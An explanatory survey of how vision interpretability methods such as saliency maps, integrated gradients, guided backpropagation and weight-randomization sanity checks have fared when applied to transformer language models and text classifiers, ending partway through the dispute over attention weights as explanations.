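# How interpretability methods built for vision models have fared on language models

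## Image classifiers, language models and what it means for a method to carry over

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a trained neural network stand for and how they combine into an output. The field exists because people choose a network's layout and training data, but training sets its millions of weights (adjustable numbers). Researchers developed many of the best-known tools between about 2013 and 2020 on image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to a category. They have since shifted their attention to language models, which predict text, and now use many of the same tools there. A tool that gave sound results on photographs may also do so on text, or it may produce output that only looks similar. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of both kinds of network.

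### An image classifier

Researchers usually study InceptionV1, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) and entered in that year's ImageNet competition. It takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all, and gives a score for each of 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. It has 22 layers with weights.

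Most of these layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same pattern gets the same response wherever it appears. Each grid produces one map of responses, called a channel. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative response with zero. One early layer, for example, has 480 channels, each a map of 28 by 28 positions. Researchers usually count a channel as one neuron, since it is a single detector applied at many places, and they call its response to an input its activation. By this count, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough, according to the online journal Distill, for a group of people to go through one by one.

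Some of those neurons are easy to describe. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a family of neurons in that same early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation (*Zoom In*). Later layers contain neurons that respond to dog heads and neurons that respond to cars. One late neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to things with nothing obvious in common, in this case cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

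Many tools also need gradients. A gradient states how much one number in the network would change if another changed slightly. During training, an algorithm called back-propagation computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to each weight, and the optimizer nudges the weights accordingly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the weights fixed and took the gradient with respect to the pixels. Near a particular image I₀, the score S for a category is roughly a straight-line function of the image,

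S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀,

and the size of each entry of w shows how sensitive the score is to that pixel. A single backward pass through the network gives all 150,000 entries. Following the same gradient uphill, step after step, turns a blank image into one that the network scores highly for "goose" or "dumbbell". The approximation holds only close to I₀, a limit that matters for nearly every gradient method.

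### A transformer language model

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most interpretability work now uses. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers kept separately at each token position, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving out a normalization step, a layer does this to the stream h:

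h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer (GPT-3 has 96), a final matrix converts the vector at each position into scores for the next token.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the vector back to its original length. The entries of the expanded vector are the language model's neurons, its closest equivalent to InceptionV1's channels.

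Attention has no counterpart in InceptionV1. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token position to another. For every pair of positions i and j, a head computes a weight A(i,j) from how well a "query" vector at i matches a "key" vector at j. It then adds to position i a sum of what it extracted from the other positions, weighted by A(i,j). In "The keys to the cabinet", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to "cabinet", where the model has to predict "is" or "are".

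### Four differences that matter to a tool

Pixel values vary continuously, but tokens are discrete. If a gradient shows that making a pixel slightly redder would raise a score, one can make that change and still have an image. A language model also has gradients with respect to its embedding vectors, but a small step away from the vector for "cat" usually lands on a point that corresponds to no token, so the altered input is not text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) gave this as the reason nobody had yet synthesized inputs for language models as Simonyan and others had for classifiers. According to *ContextBench* (2025), methods that relax the choice of token into something continuous had partly succeeded on smaller models.

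Checking the output is also slower for language models. Anyone can see at a glance whether a synthesized image contains curves, and can look over a hundred such images in a few minutes. Text has to be read, and text produced by optimization is often a jumble of scripts, punctuation and word fragments. For *ADAPT* (2026), a recent method of this kind, three raters read prompts for 60 internal features and judged whether a pattern was evident and whether it matched real examples. That is a lot of work for 60 features when a model may have millions. Quick visual checks can mislead, however, because a picture that looks right is persuasive. Some saliency maps that looked right turned out to depend very little on the network's weights.

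ReLU acts on each channel separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. If two channels have values 3 and −3, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees before ReLU and rotated back afterward, the values are still 3 and −3. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single channel responds to. In the residual stream, by contrast, layers read and add information only through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. In theory, then, a single entry of the stream has no particular meaning, and a tool that inspects single units has to be applied to the MLP neurons or else search for meaningful directions.

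In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream do stand out, but apparently as a by-product of training and not because the model relies on them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of those coordinates took on extreme values in a typical layer. Randomly rotating a trained model barely changed its performance, so the model did not need those particular axes. When they trained a model with a different random rotation at each read and write, it performed as well as before and the outliers in the stream disappeared. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

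Finally, attention changes which positions exchange information from one input to the next. The weights between two InceptionV1 neurons link the same relative positions in every image, although ReLU and pooling affect how much gets through. Olah and colleagues could therefore lay out the 5 by 5 grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one and see positive values arranged in a curve. A transformer's attention weights fix only the rules for matching tokens and for what to copy, so the connections between positions depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues concluded that transformers needed a rather different approach from InceptionV1, and they began with models of at most two layers and no MLPs. They acknowledged that they had made much less progress on MLP layers, the part of a transformer that contains neurons in the sense used for vision models.

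### Four questions for a tool that has moved

A report that a vision tool "works" on language models can mean at least four things, listed here roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest: researchers can run the tool on a language model, its output depends on what the model learned, it predicts what happens when someone alters the model, or it beats a simpler method at a real task.

Suppose a hotel chain has a small language model that scores guest reviews from 0 (unhappy) to 1 (happy), and an engineer wants to know what one of its neurons does. The engineer uses a standard procedure from image work, which is to collect the neuron's top-activating examples, the real inputs on which it is most active, and see what they share. This is easy to run on the language model because it needs only reviews and the neuron's activations on them. The top ten reviews all complain of dirty rooms, so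 the engineer labels the neuron "dirt".

To find out whether the label reflects anything the model learned, the engineer replaces the model's weights with random numbers and repeats the exercise. This check is called a randomization test. Random weights still give different words different activations, so they can produce a list of ten reviews that all contain "towels" and appear to share a theme. If the lists from the randomized model are as coherent as those from the real one, their coherence is not evidence of learning.

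Suppose the real lists are clearly better. The engineer then predicts that holding this neuron at zero will raise the average score of reviews about dirt from 0.2 to about 0.5 and leave the scores of complaints about noise unchanged. If that happens, and silencing randomly chosen neurons has no similar effect, the label has passed a serious test. If the average for dirt reviews doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the label may be wrong, or the neuron may matter but other parts of the model make up for its loss.

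The chain wants to forward complaints about dirt to housekeeping. The neuron detects 80 out of 100 of them, while a search for "dirty", "filthy" and "stained" finds 90, with no more false alarms than the neuron. The chain should therefore use the word search, even though the engineer has learned something true about the model.

A tool can also pass a later test while failing an earlier one. The neuron might have flagged complaints better than any word search even if silencing it had no effect on the scores, because a neuron's activation can carry information that the model never uses. Success at a task and a correct explanation therefore do not guarantee each other.

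Researchers disagree about how much the practical test should count. Olah and colleagues wanted to hold interpretability to the standards of a natural science, so that anyone who understands a circuit (a group of connected neurons that does an identifiable job) should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding more broadly, as knowledge of a network's mechanisms that lets someone predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. On either view, an explanation can be true even if a word search performs better, but the comparison helps show whether the tool is worth using. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that many papers never compare a new method with plain alternatives such as random activations,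 single neurons or tests of the model's outward behaviour.

### Tools and findings

"Carrying over" is also ambiguous because a tool and a finding can carry over independently. For example, collecting top-activating examples is a tool that helped lead to the finding that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, so the finding held up across several vision architectures, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Nobody expects to find curve detectors in a language model, but researchers can collect top-activating examples from one without changing the procedure.

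A finding about vision models can also carry over to language models and make some methods less useful there. Researchers found polysemantic neurons in vision models, and these proved to be widespread in language models too. Tools that explain one neuron at a time therefore lost much of their appeal, and researchers turned to methods that look for directions shared among many neurons.

When researchers find that an interpretability method is reliable, the finding covers only the models they tested it on. The evidence for curve detectors was unusually thorough and included artificial curves at every angle, rotated photographs, and a set of hand-written weights that closely imitated the real detectors. Based on such cases, Olah and colleagues judged that a synthesized image plus top-activating examples was already quite strong evidence of what a neuron does. That judgement came from experience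 with images, and the work on curves cannot show whether it holds for a neuron that responds to sarcasm or to the second half of a legal citation.

### From 2013 to 2026

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (November 2013), Zeiler and Fergus showed which inputs excite individual channels, and covered parts of photographs to see which parts the classifier needed. Simonyan and colleagues published gradient-based methods a month later. The transformer was introduced in 2017, the same year as an influential set of synthesized images for InceptionV1's neurons, and in 2018 saliency maps failed their first well-known randomization tests. Olah and colleagues launched the circuits programme on InceptionV1 in March 2020, and by December 2021 several of the same people were analysing small transformers. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of features from large language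 models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Synthesized inputs came late to language models, with Thompson and colleagues in January 2024, and were still under development in 2026. That year, Barez and colleagues still listed as an open problem which of the field's concepts, tools and findings are specific to transformers.

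Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that researchers in language processing had been analysing the insides of their own models since about 2016. They sometimes borrowed saliency maps from vision, but relied more on studies of attention and single neurons, and on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. They had a popular workshop by 2018. The circuits researchers mostly did not engage with this community when they switched to language in 2021. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, the circuits researchers then reinvented some of its methods and repeated several of its arguments, including the one over correlation and causation.

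## Saliency maps on image classifiers and the tests they failed

A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it mattered to a classifier's output, and people usually view it as a heat map beside the photograph. In 2018 researchers began checking whether such maps depend on what the network has learned, and maps from some popular methods seemed hardly to depend on it. If a network labels a picture "junco" and one of these methods highlights the bird, the map may not show that the network recognized the bird.

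### How the methods score a pixel

The plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is ∂S/∂x, where x is the image and S is the score for one category. Its maps tend to look noisy. It can also miss evidence entirely, a problem known as saturation. Suppose the score rises with one pixel's brightness, here called x, until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that S = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though this pixel accounts for the whole score.

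Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x. In a linear model with weights w, this gives wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly what pixel i contributes to the score. The saturated pixel still gets an attribution of 0, because its value of 2 is multiplied by a gradient of 0.

Integrated gradients does. It starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, brightens it gradually into the real image, and averages the gradient along the way:

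IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

For the saturated pixel, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the pixel's change in value, 2, gives 1, the full score. In general, the pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄). A black pixel gets zero because its value never changes along the path.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. At each ReLU, ordinary back-propagation lets a gradient through only if the unit was active on the way forward. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the gradient itself be positive. If R is the gradient arriving from above and f the unit's activation, it passes down

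1[f > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R,

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The resulting maps are crisp, and this made the method popular.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels are small maps Aᵏ. It averages the gradient of the score S over all positions in channel k to get a weight αₖ, then computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). This gives a coarse heatmap of the region that raised the score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

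### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant for debugging a network must change when the network changes. In their weight test, they computed a map for a trained network, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

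For its label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only memorize, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be showing a relationship between images and labels.

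The team randomized Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, in 17 stages after it had been trained on ImageNet. They also used a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

The researchers compared saliency maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree when their pixels are ranked by score, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. One used the signed scores and the other used their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. As a baseline, the researchers compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

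The plain gradient passed both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM did too. Grad-CAM's result was less clear, because on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation, which failed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed as the weights were randomized. When the labels were shuffled, the guided backpropagation map did change, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The team also tried guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from a fully random one were almost indistinguishable, which is alarming if radiologists are meant to rely on them.

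Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results when Inception v3 was randomized in stages, starting with the top layers. Several stages in, both maps still showed the outline of the bird, and SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The learned weights had determined which pixels counted for the category and which against it, but the usual heat map doesn't show this distinction.

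### Why a random network can draw the image

A very small example shows how the split arises. Take a black image of three by three pixels with a vertical stroke down the middle, and a linear model, whose gradient is just its weights. The six black pixels have value 0, so gradient times input gives them 0 whatever the weights are. Only the stroke can differ:

| Pixel in the stroke | Brightness | Trained weight | Trained product | Random weight | Random product |
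|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Bottom | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

When drawn as absolute values, both maps show a bright vertical stroke on black, and their rank correlation over the nine pixels is 0.98. With the signs kept, the correlation is −0.15, because the top and bottom of the stroke are evidence against the category in the random model. The random model's plain gradient would have been noise over all nine pixels, with no stroke.

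Sundararajan and Taly, two researchers at Google, had already raised this point in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a response to the same group's 2018 workshop paper named in the title. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two maps from integrated gradients agree on them automatically. When they compared only the other pixels, the correlation between maps dropped sharply once they randomized the output layer, and levelled off at around 0.4. Most of that remaining correlation also came from the image, since multiplying an image's pixels by two unrelated random vectors gave maps with an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the attributions and included all pixels, the correlation went to zero.

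Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that integrated gradients scores depend on the model's weights, at least on MNIST, but not that the pictures people look at reflect this. They conceded that careless display can lose the information in the scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, later confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the weights. They also reported that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

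### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training or classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, most of all for guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges tend to lie on the object in the picture, so an edge detector also appears to pick out the evidence for the right category. If the photograph shows a bird, a viewer who expects the network to use the bird will see it highlighted in both the saliency map and the edge detector's output.

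Adebayo and colleagues also explained why saliency maps of convolutional networks show edges, using a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. Each pixel feeds into nine ReLU units, each through a different filter weight, and the gradient at the pixel is the sum of the weights leading to active units. In a patch of uniform brightness, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. The edges therefore appear even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggested only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks.

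### Why guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a fuller explanation for guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, published a few months before the randomization tests. They started with a randomly weighted network consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer.

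Take one patch y of the image. Each filter w that responds to it has w·y > 0, so it points at least roughly in the direction of y. The backward pass adds up these filters, each multiplied by its weight in the output layer. With the ordinary gradient, about half of those output weights are positive and half negative, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones. What remains is a sum, with positive weights only, of random vectors that all lean towards y. Their sideways components cancel and the shared component adds up:

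E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] ∝ y/‖y‖

Each patch thus returns approximately itself, up to scale, and the overlapping patches together redraw the image. The category never enters the calculation.

The cancellation works well only if there are many filters relative to the number of pixels each one covers, and convolutional filters cover few pixels. For filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights, Nie and colleagues estimated that at most on the order of a thousand would bring the error below 0.1. In practice, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognizable image of a cat. A random fully connected network, in which every hidden unit sees the whole image, produced only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, it did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

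In a trained VGG-16, another standard classifier, the reconstruction is only partial because trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. It still hardly depends on the category. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also found that it made little difference whether the fully connected layers at the top of the network were trained or random, as long as the convolutional layers were trained.

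### Objections to the tests

Researchers came to expect new methods to pass the weight test. They also began using it to rank methods, treating a bigger change in the saliency map as a sign of a better explanation. Most of the later criticism concerns ranking, but one objection also applies to using the test as a pass or fail check.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images can make a good method fail the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. They designed tasks in which a random network could not produce the right map by luck. In one, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the object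 from one group of categories. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the fine-tuned one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

This probably doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues. A network trained to disregard baboons can learn convolutional filters that drop baboon patches, and guided backpropagation would then redraw only the rest of the image. The map would depend on the trained weights but still be a poor guide to why the network preferred "espresso" to some other category. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, done properly, may be too weak to distinguish between the methods.

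The order of randomization matters too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noted that when the top layers are random, the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If a layer has two equally large groups of active units, one ten times as active as the other, their formula gives about a 3% chance that random weights let the weak group outweigh the strong one. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomizing a single layer left the category scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

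They also criticize the similarity measures. SSIM depends on how two patches vary together, so a method that drew random noise would produce unrelated maps with a similarity near zero, which counts as a perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which may have made the plain gradient look better than it is.

Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by a different test, covering the highest-scoring regions of an image with a blurred copy and measuring how far the category's score falls. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, though it had ranked below them in the randomization test. That doesn't settle which ranking is right. Binder and colleagues admit that partly blurred images are unlike anything the network was trained on. A map that merely finds outlines may also do well, because covering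 an object's outlines makes it hard to recognize. Binder and colleagues recommended using randomization only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights have any effect on the map.

A method's failure may also be easy to repair. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed gradient times input so that categories compete for each pixel. The changed method uses the gradients of all the category scores and sets some pixels to zero, and it passed the sanity checks.

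### The revised tests and what survives

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), addresses noise in the maps. It adds slight random noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 resulting maps before comparing the trained and randomized networks, working from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods scored worse than on the original test, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34.

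Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's pixel scores into bins and computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread out. The result is the relative rise in entropy once the whole network is random:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the method scores 0.25. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient on this test. Part of the reason may be that a noisy map has little room to become more complex. If so, the new test has its own bias against noisy methods. The test also failed in some settings to rank randomly generated maps last.

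Hedström and colleagues compared the reliability of the three versions by checking whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. The original version did not come first in any of the 16 settings. Many of the differences were small, and the top score in each setting was between 0.55 and 0.74 out of 1, so none of the three is very dependable.

All ten saliency methods in their experiments changed to some extent when the network was randomized, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test. The 2018 paper therefore went too far in claiming that some methods are independent of the model. Its ranking of methods should also be dropped, but its narrower findings hold up better. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the top-down procedure on VGG-16, and guided backpropagation and several related methods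 were again insensitive to the higher layers, as the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts. These methods are a bad choice for questions about how a network decides between categories. Nobody has rebutted the 2018 paper's most general point, that a map can look entirely convincing even when its appearance comes mostly from the image and the architecture.

Even so, the original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, from the top layer down, and reported the absolute rank correlation, much as in 2018.

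### Whether the maps help anyone

Passing a randomization test shows only that a map contains some information about the network, not that people can use it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can in a 2020 study with a planted fault. They put every bird in a training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and it told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture. All the saliency methods they tried, including guided backpropagation, put weight on the background, so the maps did contain information about the fault.

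They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each person saw photographs, the model's predictions, and maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating fell from 4 for a sound model to 2 for a model that relied on a planted background cue. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most people noticed that the maps for the model with the planted cue highlighted something unexpected, yet some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected other faulty models, such as one with a randomized top layer, far more firmly, but because the predicted breeds were wrong and rarely because of the maps. The researchers cautioned that people might rely on the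 maps more in a task where they could not judge the labels themselves.

The cue in that experiment was easy to see, but in practice someone checking a model doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They found saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation ineffective, especially for a cue like a slight blur of the background. Saliency maps also falsely flagged models that did not use the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanations in the same situation and concluded that some of them may work.

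Saliency maps have also done poorly as an aid to everyday decisions. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people saw an image with a classifier's label and confidence and had to decide whether the label was correct. On ImageNet, people who saw three similar example images did better than people who saw saliency maps. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the classifier did on its own. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps had some benefits but more often made no difference, and in a fair number of cases made performance worse. A recurring problem was that maps led people to accept the classifier's wrong answers.

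## Highlighting words instead of pixels

Saliency methods need an output score and an input with gradients. A text classifier supplies both, so researchers could apply these methods to language almost unchanged. The result is a sentence with some of its words shaded. Researchers must also decide how to combine the numbers in a word's embedding into one importance score and what to replace the word with to represent its absence, two choices that hardly arise with pixels.

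### One score per token

The method takes the gradient with respect to a word's embedding, because a word isn't itself a number. In the standard version of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, an embedding has 768 entries, so the gradient has 768 numbers per token, none of which means anything to a reader. To get one score per token, most methods multiply each number by the matching entry of the embedding and add up the products. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) applies integrated gradients to text by multiplying the averaged gradient, entry by entry, by the token's embedding minus a baseline embedding and adding up the products.

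An invented model scores the hotel review "noisy but clean" using embeddings with two entries each. For each token, the model doubles the first entry and subtracts the second, then adds up the results to get the review's score. The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so averaging doesn't change it. The table shows the attributions for two baselines, the zero vector and a padding token (filler that brings sentences to equal length) with the embedding (0.5, 0.2).

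| Token | Embedding | Zero baseline | Padding baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| noisy | (−1.0, 1.0) | −2.0 − 1.0 = −3.0 | −3.0 − 0.8 = −3.8 |
| but | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.0 | −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8 |
| clean | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 |
| Total | | −0.5 | −2.9 |

Both columns are correct in the method's own terms, because each total equals the review's score minus the baseline's. The review scores −0.5, the baseline of three zero vectors scores 0, and the baseline of three padding tokens scores 2.4. However, the word "but" is neutral with one baseline and counts against the hotel with the other, even though the model is the same.

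### No token means "nothing"

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that a black picture is a natural baseline for images because it contains no information. Text has no equally obvious baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for one classifier: zeros, padding, a mask token, and the mean of all embeddings.

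Each baseline has drawbacks. The zero vector is not a word, and *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) suggested that using it might explain why integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern. Padding was the usual choice when *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) appeared, but its embedding may happen to be close to that of a real word. The mask token seems better for models like BERT, because training them to fill in masked words should keep the mask about equally far from all words. The model's output on a baseline should be near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) found that for sequences of 25 tokens or more, it was 0.05 to 0.08 with masks and 0.69 to 1.12 with padding. For a single token, both gave about 1.4.

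Most current language models predict the next token and never see a mask token in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that such models have not learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information either. This makes the baseline problem worse for them than for the BERT-style classifiers on which researchers developed these methods.

### The randomization tests on text

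In 2021 Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the randomization tests on both kinds of model. They used Inception for images and, for text, a BERT classifier they had fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They randomized the weights from the top layer down, with ten random draws per layer. They then compared integrated gradients before and after, both with and without the final step of multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline.

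On images, the maps made without that multiplication looked random from the third layer on. With it, the picture still showed through, and the SSIM score was about twice as high. On text, both versions lost their resemblance to the original, with a median cosine similarity close to zero (1 means the scores are proportional, 0 that they are unrelated). For the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie", the shading looked arbitrary as soon as the top layer was random. Shuffling the training labels changed the shading too.

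Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to an image's outlines, which the multiplication copies into the map. Embeddings have no outlines, and adding up their entries lets positive and negative contributions cancel out, as they do for "but" in the table above.

However, the contrast is partly due to how similarity was measured. The main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When the team used rank correlation for both, it fell to about zero for images as well. As in 2018, the image maps had failed mainly because outlines from the image still showed through, and a row of shaded words has no outline. The evidence on text is also thin. It comes from one BERT model, with results for single sentences and a check on ten. The example sentence has only seven tokens, and two unrelated lists of seven scores can agree quite well by chance, which may be why the correlations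 varied more on text than on images.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many researchers in language processing saw no need for gradients, because their models seemed to have a saliency map built in. An attention layer gives every word a weight, the weights add up to 1, and a heat map of them looks like an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these weights really explain a model's predictions. They used BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer that averages the results to make a prediction.

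Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much deleting a word changes the output. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They explain that a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every position, so a high weight at the position of "waste" is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

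Next they shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. Finally they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was", and the model's output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. Moving the weights did change the prediction for positive cases, which seem to depend on a few telling words.

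Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. In the model, a trained component computes the weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Besides, a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own:

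- They made all weights equal. On a set of news articles the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, went only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention that a model hardly needs can't explain much. On the diabetes task F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model with eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes the weights already differed a good deal between seeds, which makes the altered weights less striking.
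- They gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights that it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. In the simpler network, such weights usually did much worse than the originals: 0.503 on diabetes, and 0.700 against 0.905 on film reviews.

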